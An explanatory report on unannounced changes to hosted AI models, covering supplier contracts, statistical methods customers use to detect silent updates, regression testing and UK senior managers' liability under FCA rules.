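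For most deployers, the risk is smaller than one might infer from "six of nine". The clause in OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids customers from using output to develop competing AI models, which a building society is not doing when it checks its own complaint letters. An explicit ban is more of a problem, and a firm facing one should get written permission to test the service for its own purposes and to show the results to its supervisor.

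### Why pinning is only a partial answer

Suppliers recommend pinning model versions. In early December 2026, OpenAI's *API Overview* told customers to expect changes in behaviour between snapshots, and said the best way to get consistent results was to use pinned versions and run tests. In 2025 Anthropic recommended specific versions for live products because its aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

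It can be hard to tell from a model's name whether it is pinned. On Anthropic's API, claude-opus-4-5 is an alias, while claude-opus-4-6 is a snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation, and says it is a common misconception that the newer undated names point to the latest version. A manager who reads only the firm's list of models could easily mistake an alias for a snapshot, or the reverse.

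Even a correctly pinned model can behave differently from one month to the next. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each word from the model's predictions) may change. Anthropic expects the effects to be "minor", but says an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts to behave unexpectedly. A change that is minor for Anthropic's customers as a whole may still matter to a debt adviser if a stricter classifier starts to block messages from people who mention suicide.

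Some suppliers are also removing tools for keeping answers repeatable. Setting the temperature to zero used to be a common precaution, but Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support custom temperature values.

Suppliers eventually retire old snapshots, and a firm that has adapted a model to its own work may lose the adapted version too. Some lenders fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, such as past complaints and approved replies. When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform, so a lender whose fine-tuned model retires after that date can't repeat the training on a newer model there.

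Staying on an old version also has risks. Because Anthropic releases an updated model under a new ID, a firm that keeps the old ID misses any improvements to the weights, including those that correct unsafe behaviour. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warned that deprecated models were likely to be less reliable than active ones. By contrast, the image fix of September 2026 reached every customer at once, and none could postpone it. Pinning is still the better default for letters and decisions that affect customers, but the firm needs someone to read about each new version and decide whether waiting is safe.

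### Clauses a deployer can ask for

Financial rules require certain terms in some outsourcing contracts, but a deployer can ask for protection against model changes in any contract. The law firm Morgan Lewis sees no settled market practice on who should bear the risk of faulty AI work (*AI Deliverables and Liability*, September 2026). It reports that broad disclaimers are still common for standard AI products, while sophisticated customers increasingly seek testing obligations, measurable accuracy standards and real remedies. The firm recommends giving each risk to the party that controls it. Its advice concerns work that a vendor produces with AI, but the reasoning should apply at least as strongly to model updates, since the supplier alone decides when to make them.

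The most important clause defines a material change, because the other protections depend on it. The definition could cover changes to the weights, system prompt, safety classifiers, retrieval, routing and tools, plus any other change that moves the results on an agreed set of test cases by more than an agreed amount. A deployer should avoid a definition that covers only "the model" or only a loss of functionality. The test-case threshold is close to the triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose for regulation. To set it, the two sides would first need to run the same version several times and measure how much the results ordinarily vary, so that this variation does not trigger the clause.

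The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees permitted changes to medical devices in advance, in predetermined change control plans. The supplier of a hosted AI model normally makes the change first and then decides whether to tell anyone. Abraham and Bucknall mention medical devices, aviation and pharmaceuticals as industries that already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they do not claim that AI poses identical risks. A contract can also set out permitted changes in advance, without a regulator. It might let the supplier add server capacity or fix security holes freely, but require notice before the supplier changes the routing or the system prompt.

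For planned changes, 30 days' notice would let many firms run their tests before the new version reaches customers. The contract could let the supplier make urgent safety fixes immediately if it explains them within a day. Notices should go to a shared mailbox that several people read, since an email to the employee who opened the account may go unread.

The deployer should also ask for a period when the old and new versions run in parallel, so it can send the same cases to both and compare the answers. A rollback clause would let it return to the old version if something goes wrong after the switch. The clause needs to cover the system prompt and classifiers as well as the weights. Otherwise the supplier could restore the old weights but keep the new prompt and classifiers, and the fault might remain.

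A change log should record what changed and at what hour, because several versions can run under one name in a single week, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025.

When the deployer buys from a vendor, these promises have to pass down the chain. The vendor undertakes to obtain the same terms from the host and the developer, which lawyers call flow-down. A small vendor may be unable to get them, but it can still promise to pin the model, forward any notice within two working days and announce its own changes to prompts and documents, all of which it controls.

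The exit clause should give the deployer enough time to discover a problem. A exit period of sixty days from discovering a material change would be far more useful than one of five business days from receiving an email. The clause should also release the deployer from any remaining minimum spend and let it take its prompts, test cases and records.

*AI Model Updates* (July 2026), from the research and advisory company Gartner, urges technology firms to write contracts that treat "behavioral drift" as a natural characteristic of AI, not a breach of warranty. It also recommends separate liability caps for automated decisions and making customers responsible for monitoring high-risk results. A lender that signs such a contract has agreed to watch for changes itself, and would find it awkward to tell a supervisor later that it relied on the vendor to do so.

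### When the supplier refuses

A credit union with 30 staff will not persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to rewrite a standard agreement. It may have more success with the vendor of its complaints tool, because a single customer matters to that vendor. The vendor may also be able to choose a host that retires models later, or to build on a pinned snapshot instead of an alias. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date. A credit union could hardly justify the cost alone, but a vendor with two hundred similar customers might.

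A firm can take some precautions without anyone's consent. OpenAI's API now includes a shutdown date for models due to be retired, which a simple program can check every morning. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model, which shows whether a forgotten program is still calling an old version. Suppliers make their weakest promises about preview and beta features, so a firm can also keep those out of its dealings with customers.

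The firm should store its test cases on its own systems. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that its service for running such tests would close on 30 November. Customers who kept their cases only there had to move them while several older models were also due to retire.

A firm with the right technical staff could run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. No supplier could then change the model remotely, but the firm would have to handle security, maintenance and safety fixes itself. Most small firms will find it easier to limit what the hosted model does. If the supplier won't promise notice and the firm can't test each version, the model can still sort incoming complaints for staff, who read them and write the final replies.

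## How a customer can detect an unannounced change

A deployer that suspects a silent update needs one test to find out whether the model has changed and another to find out whether the change matters for its own work. Cheap automatic probes can show within a day or so that a model's output has shifted, but they also react to changes that no borrower would notice. To find out whether complaint letters have got worse, a firm needs to test the model on several hundred of its own cases.

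### Tracking log probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the system picks one, partly at random. Some suppliers return the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities along with the answer. A log probability of 0 means certainty, −0.20 means about 82%, and −2.10 means about 12%. These figures are more informative than the chosen token because they can change while the token stays the same.

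Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a test for changes:

1. Send the same tiny prompt, the letter "x", many times, and ask for one token back each time.
2. Average the log probability of each candidate token over one period, then do the same for a later period.
3. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic.
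4. Run a permutation test to see how often chance alone would produce a statistic that large.

Suppose a model answers "x" with either "Hello" or "It". Their log probabilities average −0.20 and −2.10 in the first week, and −0.35 and −1.80 in the second. The differences are 0.15 and 0.30, so the statistic, which is their average, is 0.225. The probability of "Hello" has fallen from about 82% to 70%, and the probability of "It" has risen from about 12% to 17%.

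A statistic of 0.225 looks like a change, but it doesn't prove one by itself, because log probabilities vary even between identical requests. Suppliers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. The amount of variation differs between models, so 0.225 could be unusually large for one model but normal for another.

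The permutation test measures this noise. It pools the responses from both weeks, splits them at random into two groups of the original size, and recalculates the statistic. Any difference between these shuffled groups is due to chance. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.225, chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the weeks. If 300 do, the firm has no good evidence of a change.

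A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, so running it hourly would give about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule in their field study. They compared each 24-hour window with the next and reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The 0.225 in the example is below 1.0, so it would not have counted even if no shuffle had produced a value that high.

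### What the field study found

Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints (each is one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 a year per endpoint. The changes are only suspected because no provider confirmed them. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

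Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. These can change even though their weights are public, because each host chooses its own software, chips and numerical precision. The study found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is mildly reassuring for firms that use OpenAI's API, but it doesn't show that closed models in general are stable, because the study's ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google.

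Checking for changes with one request an hour would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so a firm might struggle to explain to a court why it had not done so. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of further training.

That sensitivity is a drawback for a firm that cares only about its letters, because new chips or a routine software update can set off the alarm without making any answer worse. One of the 37 changes was probably a superficial edit to a tokenizer, since the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. An alarm is a reason to run a better test, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest.

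The main limit is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them. Suppliers can also make the test more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

The test also covers only the API it queries. It would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, because they did not affect the underlying API. A lender that buys a finished complaints tool may be unable to send the letter "x" directly to the model, and would then have to ask the vendor to run the test.

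### When the supplier returns only text

A later method, B3IT, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely. With the temperature at zero, a model nearly always gives the same first token, but on these prompts it switches between two. A tiny change to the model can make one of the two stop appearing.

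To find such prompts, the researchers sent short random inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. They then recorded 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a reference and collected three new answers at each later check. Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence, because a prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. B3IT therefore averages over several prompts, normally five.

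In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, B3IT found eight changes that lasted at least four days. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed that one of these changes had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. But B3IT relies on setting a low temperature, which Anthropic's newest API version and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra no longer allow, so it may not work there in its present form.

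*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model picks from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Even when choosing "at random", a model gives some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. The researchers ask the genuine model five such questions 1,000 times each to build a fingerprint. To check a model later, they ask each question 50 times and compare the answers with the fingerprint.

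With 250 requests per check, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for four models examined closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Miao and colleagues designed it to catch resellers that swap in a cheaper model, but a deployer could record a fingerprint on the day it approves a model and compare later answers with it. Changes to settings can also trigger the test. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, small changes such as a neutral system prompt triggered it in up to 31% of checks, and some other models were more sensitive. These are false alarms for someone auditing a reseller, but a deployer may well want to know that its vendor has edited the system prompt.

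### When only some requests go to another model

A supplier's change may affect only a fraction of requests. Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. At that rate, an employee who tried five requests would have had a 42% chance of getting five normal responses.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method for detecting when a supplier diverts only some requests to another model. The customer asks for random digits or strings and counts the answers that would be unusual for the genuine model. In one set of trials with commercial models, it took roughly 64 requests to detect a diversion of 5%, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. In each case, about three of the answers came from the other model, which was typically enough to distinguish the mixture from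 the genuine model.

A version with stricter control of false alarms needed more requests. With 80 requests, it detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service 1.7% of the time. These figures cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models that Zhang and colleagues tried. The other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because the two models were closely related. This is a serious gap, since a supplier that wants to save money may well switch to a smaller model from the same family. IRIS is also designed to ignore changes to temperature or reasoning effort, so it is unsuited to detecting a change like the cut in Claude Code's default effort.

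Artificial prompts can also give misleading results if a supplier sends easy requests to a cheap model. "Pick a number" may go there every time, while a difficult complaint never does. The test would then raise an alarm about a diversion that doesn't affect the firm's work, and it could miss one that affects only long complaints.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using ordinary prompts. The method runs the genuine model on the tester's own computer, measures how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it, and counts the unusually surprising answers. With 200 requests, it detected when 10% of requests were diverted to another model at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It almost never detected one substitute, an earlier release of the same model, when the answers were long. It also needs the model's weights, so it can check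 a hosted open-weight model but not GPT or Claude.

| Method | What the customer needs | Size or cost of the checks | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | An API that returns log probabilities | About $0.14 a year for hourly requests | Changes that leave the first token alone |
| B3IT | Control of the temperature | About $0.52 a year for hourly checks of inexpensive models | Changes to models on which it finds no near-ties |
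| Miao and colleagues' test | A stored fingerprint | $0.06–0.96 for the fingerprint, then $0.003–0.048 a check | Partial diversion, which they tested only in simulations |
| IRIS | Sample answers from the genuine model and likely substitutes | 80 short requests in the stricter version | Close relatives, and changes in reasoning effort |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights and a suitable computer | Under $0.16 a check, plus 2–8 minutes of computing | Some earlier releases of the same model |

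These prices don't include the time an employee spends setting up the test and looking into alarms, which will cost far more than the requests. A small firm could reasonably choose one method, or ask its vendor to run one for all the vendor's customers.

### Testing the firm's own cases

The firm needs a regression test on its own work to check whether its letters to borrowers are still correct, because none of these methods can show that. A lender might take several hundred past complaints, remove the personal details, and have experienced staff write down what a correct reply to each must contain, such as the right decision, the deadline and the information about the ombudsman. A reply that lacks any of these counts as an error. The lender runs the test when it approves the tool and again after an alarm, an announced change or a set interval. It has to keep the first results for comparison.

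The test should send cases through the whole tool, including the vendor's system prompt and the lender's own documents. Testing the model alone through the API would miss changes in either.

The number of cases depends on how small a change the firm wants to detect. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a standard formula for sample size. For a comparison of two error rates, p₁ before and p₂ after, it becomes:

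n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real change of the chosen size four times out of five. If errors rise from 2% to 5%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0009, or about 585 cases in each run. The lender would expect about 12 errors before the change and 29 after it.

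To detect a rise in errors from 2% to 3%, the lender needs about 3,800 cases in each run. The difference is a third as large, and because the formula squares it, the lender needs between six and seven times as many cases. A rise of one percentage point can still matter, because a lender that sends 100,000 letters a year would send 1,000 more faulty ones.

With only 100 cases, a lender would detect the rise from 2% to 5% about one time in five, so finding no rise would not show that the model is unchanged.

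Asking the same question repeatedly does not solve this problem. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) points out that repeated queries to one model are not independent, so they carry less information than the same number of independent queries. Running 59 complaints ten times each gives 590 results but covers only 59 kinds of problem. The formula also treats the two runs as separate samples. A firm that uses the same cases in both runs can compare the results case by case, and may then need fewer cases.

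Marking the answers is usually the largest expense. If an employee needs three minutes for each letter, 585 letters take about 29 hours and 3,800 take 190 hours. Software can check simple points, such as whether the ombudsman's address appears. A second AI model can mark the rest, but its supplier may also change it without notice, and if it became stricter, an unchanged tool would look worse. The firm can check for this by having the second model mark some old letters again and comparing the new marks with the original ones.

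### What an average score hides

Even a large test can mislead if the firm looks only at the overall score. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test questions, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

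Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points. Of the 300 individual instructions, scores reliably rose for 34 and reliably fell for 25. A lender that looked only at the average would have approved the new model, even if one of the 25 had been its rule about warning customers in arrears.

Asking each question once is a poor way to find these cases. Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes across three upgrades, and a single run could not confirm any of them statistically. In one such run, 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of those questions had reliably got worse. The run missed another 115 questions that had reliably got worse.

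Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so a firm's routine cases may change less. They also studied announced upgrades between named models, and a silent update may be smaller. But the results make it hard to defend approving a change on an average score alone. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested measures for finding the cases at risk, such as the new model's confidence, and found that none worked for every task and update.

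A sensible compromise is to run a large, varied set of test cases once to estimate the overall error rate, and a small set of critical cases several times. The critical set might include a customer who mentions suicide, a disputed fraud and a borrower who is about to miss a legal deadline. If a model that used to handle one of these correctly now fails 20% of the time, ten attempts have an 89% chance of showing at least one failure, compared with 20% for a single attempt.

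How strictly the firm marks the answers also affects the result. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but only 0.04 points when small format differences were ignored. A misplaced heading does no harm if an employee reads the answer, but it could stop a payment if the lender's software reads the decision from the first line. In that case, the lender should count it as an error.

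Even a careful regression test covers only the problems that someone thought to include, and only the days on which it runs.

### Monitoring live work

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that tests before release are not enough because they mostly take place in controlled conditions, which can't reproduce everything that happens in real use. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers and finds no agreed standards for monitoring, so a deployer has to choose its own measures and thresholds. Complaints, overrides and outcomes are practical measures to start with, but each misses some problems.

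Complaints from people the tool affects can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but they arrive late, and many people never complain. If a fault spoils 100 of a lender's letters a week and one recipient in twenty complains, a lender that normally receives 40 complaints a week would receive 45, which is well within ordinary variation. Reading the complaints works better than counting them, because five complaints about the same missing paragraph are easy to recognise.

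An override occurs when an employee rejects or rewrites the model's output. The override rate can shift within a day of a model change. If staff usually rewrite 8% of drafts and suddenly rewrite 15%, something has probably changed, though the cause may be a new team or a new kind of complaint rather than the model. A low rate is harder to interpret, since it can mean that the drafts are good or that tired staff have stopped checking them. Staff may also approve a letter that is persuasive but wrong. If the tool acts without human approval, there are no overrides to count.

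Outcomes are closest to what the firm and its supervisor care about. A lender can track how many loans go into arrears, and a complaints team can track how often the ombudsman overturns its decisions. But a bad loan may take a year to show, and some mistakes never appear. If the model wrongly rejects an applicant, the lender will not learn that this person would have repaid.

A firm that uses an AI tool to assess applications can record each day what share the tool approves, how many cases it sends to a specialist and how long its letters are. These figures may shift within hours of an unannounced update, but they also shift when the customers change. Approvals may fall because the model has become stricter or because an advertisement attracted riskier applicants. Running the same old applications through the tool again helps to distinguish between these causes.

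Staff can also read a random sample of the tool's letters, including those that nobody complained about. If a fault affects 10% of letters, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one faulty letter. If it affects 1%, the chance is 18%. Human checking is also hard to scale up. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems.

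The measures are more useful together. If overrides jump on the day that log probabilities shift, the supplier is the most likely cause. If overrides jump but the probes show no change, the firm should first check its own documents, the vendor's system prompt and the mix of incoming cases. Some participants in the US workshops were unsure what the plan was after monitoring found an anomaly, so a firm should decide in advance who will investigate and who can switch the tool off.

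## The UK senior managers regime and its guidance on AI

Under UK law, a senior manager can be personally liable if nobody investigates an anomaly or switches off a faulty tool, even though these are usually jobs for staff well below the board. A senior manager is someone the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has approved for one of a list of top jobs, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. The main rules are in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and the regulators' handbooks, and most of them are older than the AI models firms now use.

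### The duty of responsibility

Section 66A of the Act gives the FCA three grounds for acting against a senior manager. The manager may have broken a conduct rule, been knowingly concerned in the firm's own breach, or failed in what regulators call the duty of responsibility. Section 66B gives the PRA similar powers. To use the duty of responsibility, the regulator has to establish four things:

1. The person was a senior manager at the time.
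2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement, or went on breaking it.
3. The manager was responsible for managing an activity in which the breach occurred.
4. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from occurring or continuing.

In the earlier example, a lender's complaint letters left out the information about the ombudsman for three weeks after a supplier's change. If the director in charge of complaints is an approved senior manager, the first three points are easy to establish, and the dispute would be about the fourth.

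The words "occurring or continuing" cover both the first defective letter and those that followed over the three weeks. A director might have had no reasonable way to prevent the first. By the third week, when staff had had many chances to notice the missing paragraph, the director would find it much harder to explain why the letters were still going out.

The regulator has to prove that its case is more likely than not to be true. The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 had instead provided for senior bankers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament replaced that rule with the present test in 2016.

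The change gives a manager limited help when nobody can reconstruct what the supplier did. The FCA must prove that the letters were defective and that a reasonable manager would have had them checked, but it doesn't have to prove which model wrote them. It can demand the firm's documents and interview its staff, so a manager with no record of any checks will struggle to rebut a colleague who remembers none.

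The FCA also has six years from the day it learns of misconduct to begin proceedings. A manager may therefore have to explain in 2032 how staff checked a model that its supplier retired in 2027. If the case succeeds, the FCA can fine the manager, publish a censure, or suspend or restrict the manager's approval. It has a separate power to ban people from working in the industry.

### Which manager answers for the tool

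The regulators have decided against creating a senior manager role for AI. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* says the FCA had consulted on a prescribed AI responsibility, on adding AI to existing managers' statements of responsibilities, and on guidance about reasonable steps. An article by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard on the Treasury Committee's January 2026 report says the FCA and PRA told the committee that firms did not need a dedicated role.

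The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the focus in many firms to be on the chief operations function (SMF24), whose holder usually runs the technology. The holder of the chief risk function (SMF4) normally manages the firm's risk controls. But a senior manager who is responsible for loan applications, insurance claims or complaints is also responsible for the results of an AI tool used there. Addleshaw Goddard thinks such a manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to the heads of technology and risk. Many smaller firms have neither an SMF24 nor an SMF4, so the chief executive or another director will often have to take responsibility for the tool.

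The duty can apply to several managers at once, and a supplier's update can easily reach one but not another. Suppose the operations chief's team receives an email about a new safety classifier, treats it as a technical matter and files it. The complaints director, whose customers are about to get different answers, never sees it. The FCA would look at both managers' statements of responsibilities and at how the firm actually divided the work. The operations chief might have to explain why the team didn't pass the notice on, and the complaints director might have to explain why nobody had arranged to receive such notices.

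WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) recommends assigning clear responsibility for four tasks: approving uses of AI, managing model and data risk, overseeing third-party AI services and ensuring operational resilience. An unannounced model change can involve all four, so a firm that assigns them to different people needs to settle in advance which of them decides whether the tool keeps running when an alarm is raised.

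### The conduct rules

The conduct rules are a separate route to a penalty, and the regulator doesn't need to prove that the firm broke a rule. Four of them apply specifically to senior managers:

- Take reasonable steps to ensure that the part of the business you are responsible for is controlled effectively.
- Take reasonable steps to ensure that it complies with regulatory requirements and standards.
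- Take reasonable steps to delegate only to appropriate people, and oversee effectively what they do.
- Disclose information of which the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect notice.

A bank might use a hosted model to assess loan applications and never test it after approval. If the supplier changed the model twice and both versions happened to treat applicants correctly, the duty of responsibility wouldn't apply, because there would be no underlying breach. The manager might still have broken the first conduct rule, since nobody was controlling the tool. The FCA is more likely to hear about such a case when customers have suffered. The PRA relied on a conduct rule when it fined TSB's former chief information officer in 2023.

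Where the Consumer Duty applies, managers and other staff must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This wouldn't make a manager liable for every bad answer from a chatbot. As Addleshaw Goddard points out, under the FCA's guidance a breach of the conduct rules depends on "personal culpability", meaning that the conduct was deliberate or fell below the standard that would be reasonable in the circumstances.

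The delegation rule probably has the most practical effect on the use of AI tools, because few directors can test a language model themselves. The FCA's guidance allows a manager to delegate the handling of an issue but not responsibility for it. Under the guidance, it is also a failing to lose interest in an issue after delegating it, or to accept an unsatisfactory explanation without testing it.

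The last of these could easily happen after a silent update. Staff notice a fault, the manager tells someone to ask the vendor, and the vendor replies that the model has not changed. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why the letters are wrong, so the manager should ask about the routing, the system prompt and the rest of the system layer.

### How the FCA judges a manager's steps

The FCA's guidance on the duty of responsibility is in its enforcement manual, DEPP. Section 6.2 starts from what a competent senior manager would have done at that time, in that position, with those responsibilities and in all the circumstances. It then gives a long list of factors, which the FCA does not treat as complete. The PRA has published a similar list. Neither list mentions AI, so the analysis below applies general factors to a new kind of event.

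#### What the manager knew or should have known

The FCA considers whether the manager used reasonable care with the information available and reached a reasonable conclusion. It also considers what the manager knew, or should have known, about regulators' concerns. Managers get some protection from the phrase "at that time". It would be unfair, for example, to judge a manager's choices in early April 2025 by what OpenAI published in May about sycophancy.

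That protection is much weaker by late 2026, with both post-mortems public. The consultancy Jaywing has warned that a vendor can update a model's weights overnight and so invalidate earlier testing and compliance checks. That may overstate the effect of a small update, which might leave nearly every result unchanged, but the firm doesn't know until somebody tests the tool again.

MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) summarises findings the FCA published in April, based on contact with around 140 firms during 2025. Firms found it a "challenge" to judge whether their suppliers' AI activities fitted their own risk frameworks. The FCA said it was adding no new expectations. A manager could cite the findings as evidence that the difficulty is common, though the FCA could also use them to show that the manager had notice of it.

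A senior manager doesn't have to be an expert, but is expected to seek an adequate explanation of issues in their area and, where appropriate, an independent opinion. Addleshaw Goddard objects that detailed due diligence on a proprietary "black box" may not be realistic. That is true of the model's internal workings, but a lender can still test the tool on old complaints.

#### What the manager delegated

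The FCA asks whether it was reasonable to delegate, whether the delegate had the capacity, knowledge and seniority for the job, and whether the manager supervised the work. Suppose a complaints director asks a data analyst to watch for changes in the model. The analyst sets up a good test and leaves the firm in March. The alerts keep going to the analyst's old mailbox, so nobody sees one in May about an important change. The original delegation was sensible, but the director would have difficulty showing adequate supervision because two months passed without a report and nobody asked for one.

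Managers can easily overlook whether the person checking the tool's output is senior enough to stop it. An analyst who notices that the letters have changed but has no authority to stop them has to persuade someone else, perhaps a sales director who will lose business if the tool goes offline. A manager could solve this by adding a sentence to the written delegation that allows the analyst to suspend the tool for a day.

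The FCA wrote its delegation factor with staff in mind, rather than vendors. But a manager who leaves all the testing to a vendor still faces the same basic criticism as one who delegates work to staff and doesn't check it. The outsourcing rules add more specific duties for the firm.

#### How quickly the manager reacted

Once a manager knows or should know of a suspected breach, the FCA considers whether they took reasonable steps to deal with it in a timely and appropriate way. Suppose the lender sends 200 complaint letters every working day, and all of them omit the ombudsman paragraph from the first day of the fault. An employee reports it on the afternoon of day 5, after 1,000 defective letters have gone out.

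One director has staff write the letters by hand from day 6, asks the vendor what changed and starts tracing the 1,000 customers. Another director waits for the vendor's explanation and stops the tool at the end of day 15, when the total has reached 3,000. Both may have had a reasonable system for finding the fault. But the second director is responsible for letting another 2,000 letters go out, and the supplier's secrecy can't excuse that decision, because the director already knew about the problem.

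A manager may have taken reasonable steps even if the fault takes longer to find. If it affects only 5% of letters and staff read 20 a week, they have a 64% chance of finding a faulty letter in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. A manager who found the fault in week three through that check has a reasonable case, particularly at a small firm, but one who had no check and learned about the fault from the ombudsman does not.

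#### The size of the firm and the manager's time in the job

The FCA takes account of the nature, scale and complexity of the business. It would be odd to expect a credit union with 30 staff to run hourly statistical tests, but a bank that sends millions of AI-written messages could run them for less than the cost of one employee. A firm's size should affect how it checks for changes more than whether it checks, since even the credit union can read some of its letters.

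The FCA also considers how long the manager has been in the role and how the handover went. A director who took over complaints two days ago can't be expected to know that the model behind the department's AI tool changed last autumn. After a few months, it would be fair to expect the director to have asked which AI tools the department uses and when anyone last tested them.

### What the authorities said in 2026

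On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published a report on AI in financial services. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, it concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks. It called for AI-specific stress tests and asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, including the level of assurance expected of senior managers for harm caused through AI. A manager who depends on a supplier's model needs that explanation more than the committee's other requests, because "assurance" could mean anything from a vendor's certificate to a nightly test.

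The Mills Review followed in July. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) placed it in the context of the MPs' criticism. Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework* reports that the review kept responsibility for customer outcomes with firms even where AI systems act autonomously. By the same reasoning, a supplier's decision to change its model would probably not excuse the firm either.

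The trade publication FOW (2026) had already reported in June that the FCA planned to answer the call for guidance by publishing examples of good and poor practice on AI governance and controls, as it had done in other areas of supervision.

#### The October paper

The FCA published those examples on 19 October, drawing on its supervisory work, its contact with the industry and its schemes for testing AI. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expects more scrutiny from supervisors. It advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to prove how they meet the FCA's expectations.

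The clearest message on suppliers was the FCA's warning about the risk of "overreliance" on them, reported by O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. The warning could cover dependence on one company that might fail or raise its prices, as well as too much trust in a company's tests. Only the second meaning is directly about silent updates, although a firm with no alternative supplier will also find it harder to reject a bad update.

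A manager who ignores an example of good practice does not automatically break a rule, but the examples still affect the legal test, because the FCA considers what a manager should have known about regulators' concerns. The trade press reported the warning on 20 October 2026. Since then, a manager who accepts a supplier's assurances without the firm doing its own checks has been taking a risk that the regulator has publicly identified.

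The FCA last modified the web page on 1 December. The edit may have been trivial, but a manager who relies on the examples should keep a dated copy, just as the firm should record which version of a model it tested.

Some lawyers expect the FCA to take enforcement action over AI failings it detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. This is a prediction, and supervisors can deal with most failings by telling a firm to fix them. But the FCA detected failings at so many firms that any one manager will find it harder to assume it isn't looking.

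#### The November statement on AI agents

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, covers AI agents, including those that can move money. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm builds the AI system or a third party supplies it. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) described this as a reminder, which is consistent with how the regime already worked.

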